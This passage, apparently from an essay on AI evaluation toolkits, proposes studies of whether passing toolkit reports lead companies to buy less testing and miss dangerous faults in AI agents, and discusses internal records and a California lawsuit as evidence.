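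Researchers would need to measure missed faults as well as days spent on evaluation, because a toolkit that automates ten days of routine checks and finds the same faults saves the company money without making the evaluation worse. They could have outside testers examine a sample of systems from both groups and count the serious faults they find.

An experiment could test the effect of reassurance more directly. Researchers would give several hundred teams the same AI agent, which has a dangerous fault that the toolkit can't detect. Each team would also get a budget for further testing and could keep whatever it didn't spend. A random half of the teams would receive a toolkit report in which every metric passes. If those teams bought less testing and missed the fault more often, the report would have caused the difference. A further group could get the same report with a plain statement of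 what the metrics don't cover, to show whether that statement is enough to fix the problem.

The experiment would not show what companies do with real budgets. Internal records might be the best evidence of that. If a company had planned to have outsiders attack its customer service agent but cancelled the test after seeing a low defect rate, its emails would show this. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some internal records of this kind public, but they would concern a developer's own evaluations. Companies that buy toolkits seldom have to explain in court which tests they decided not to run.
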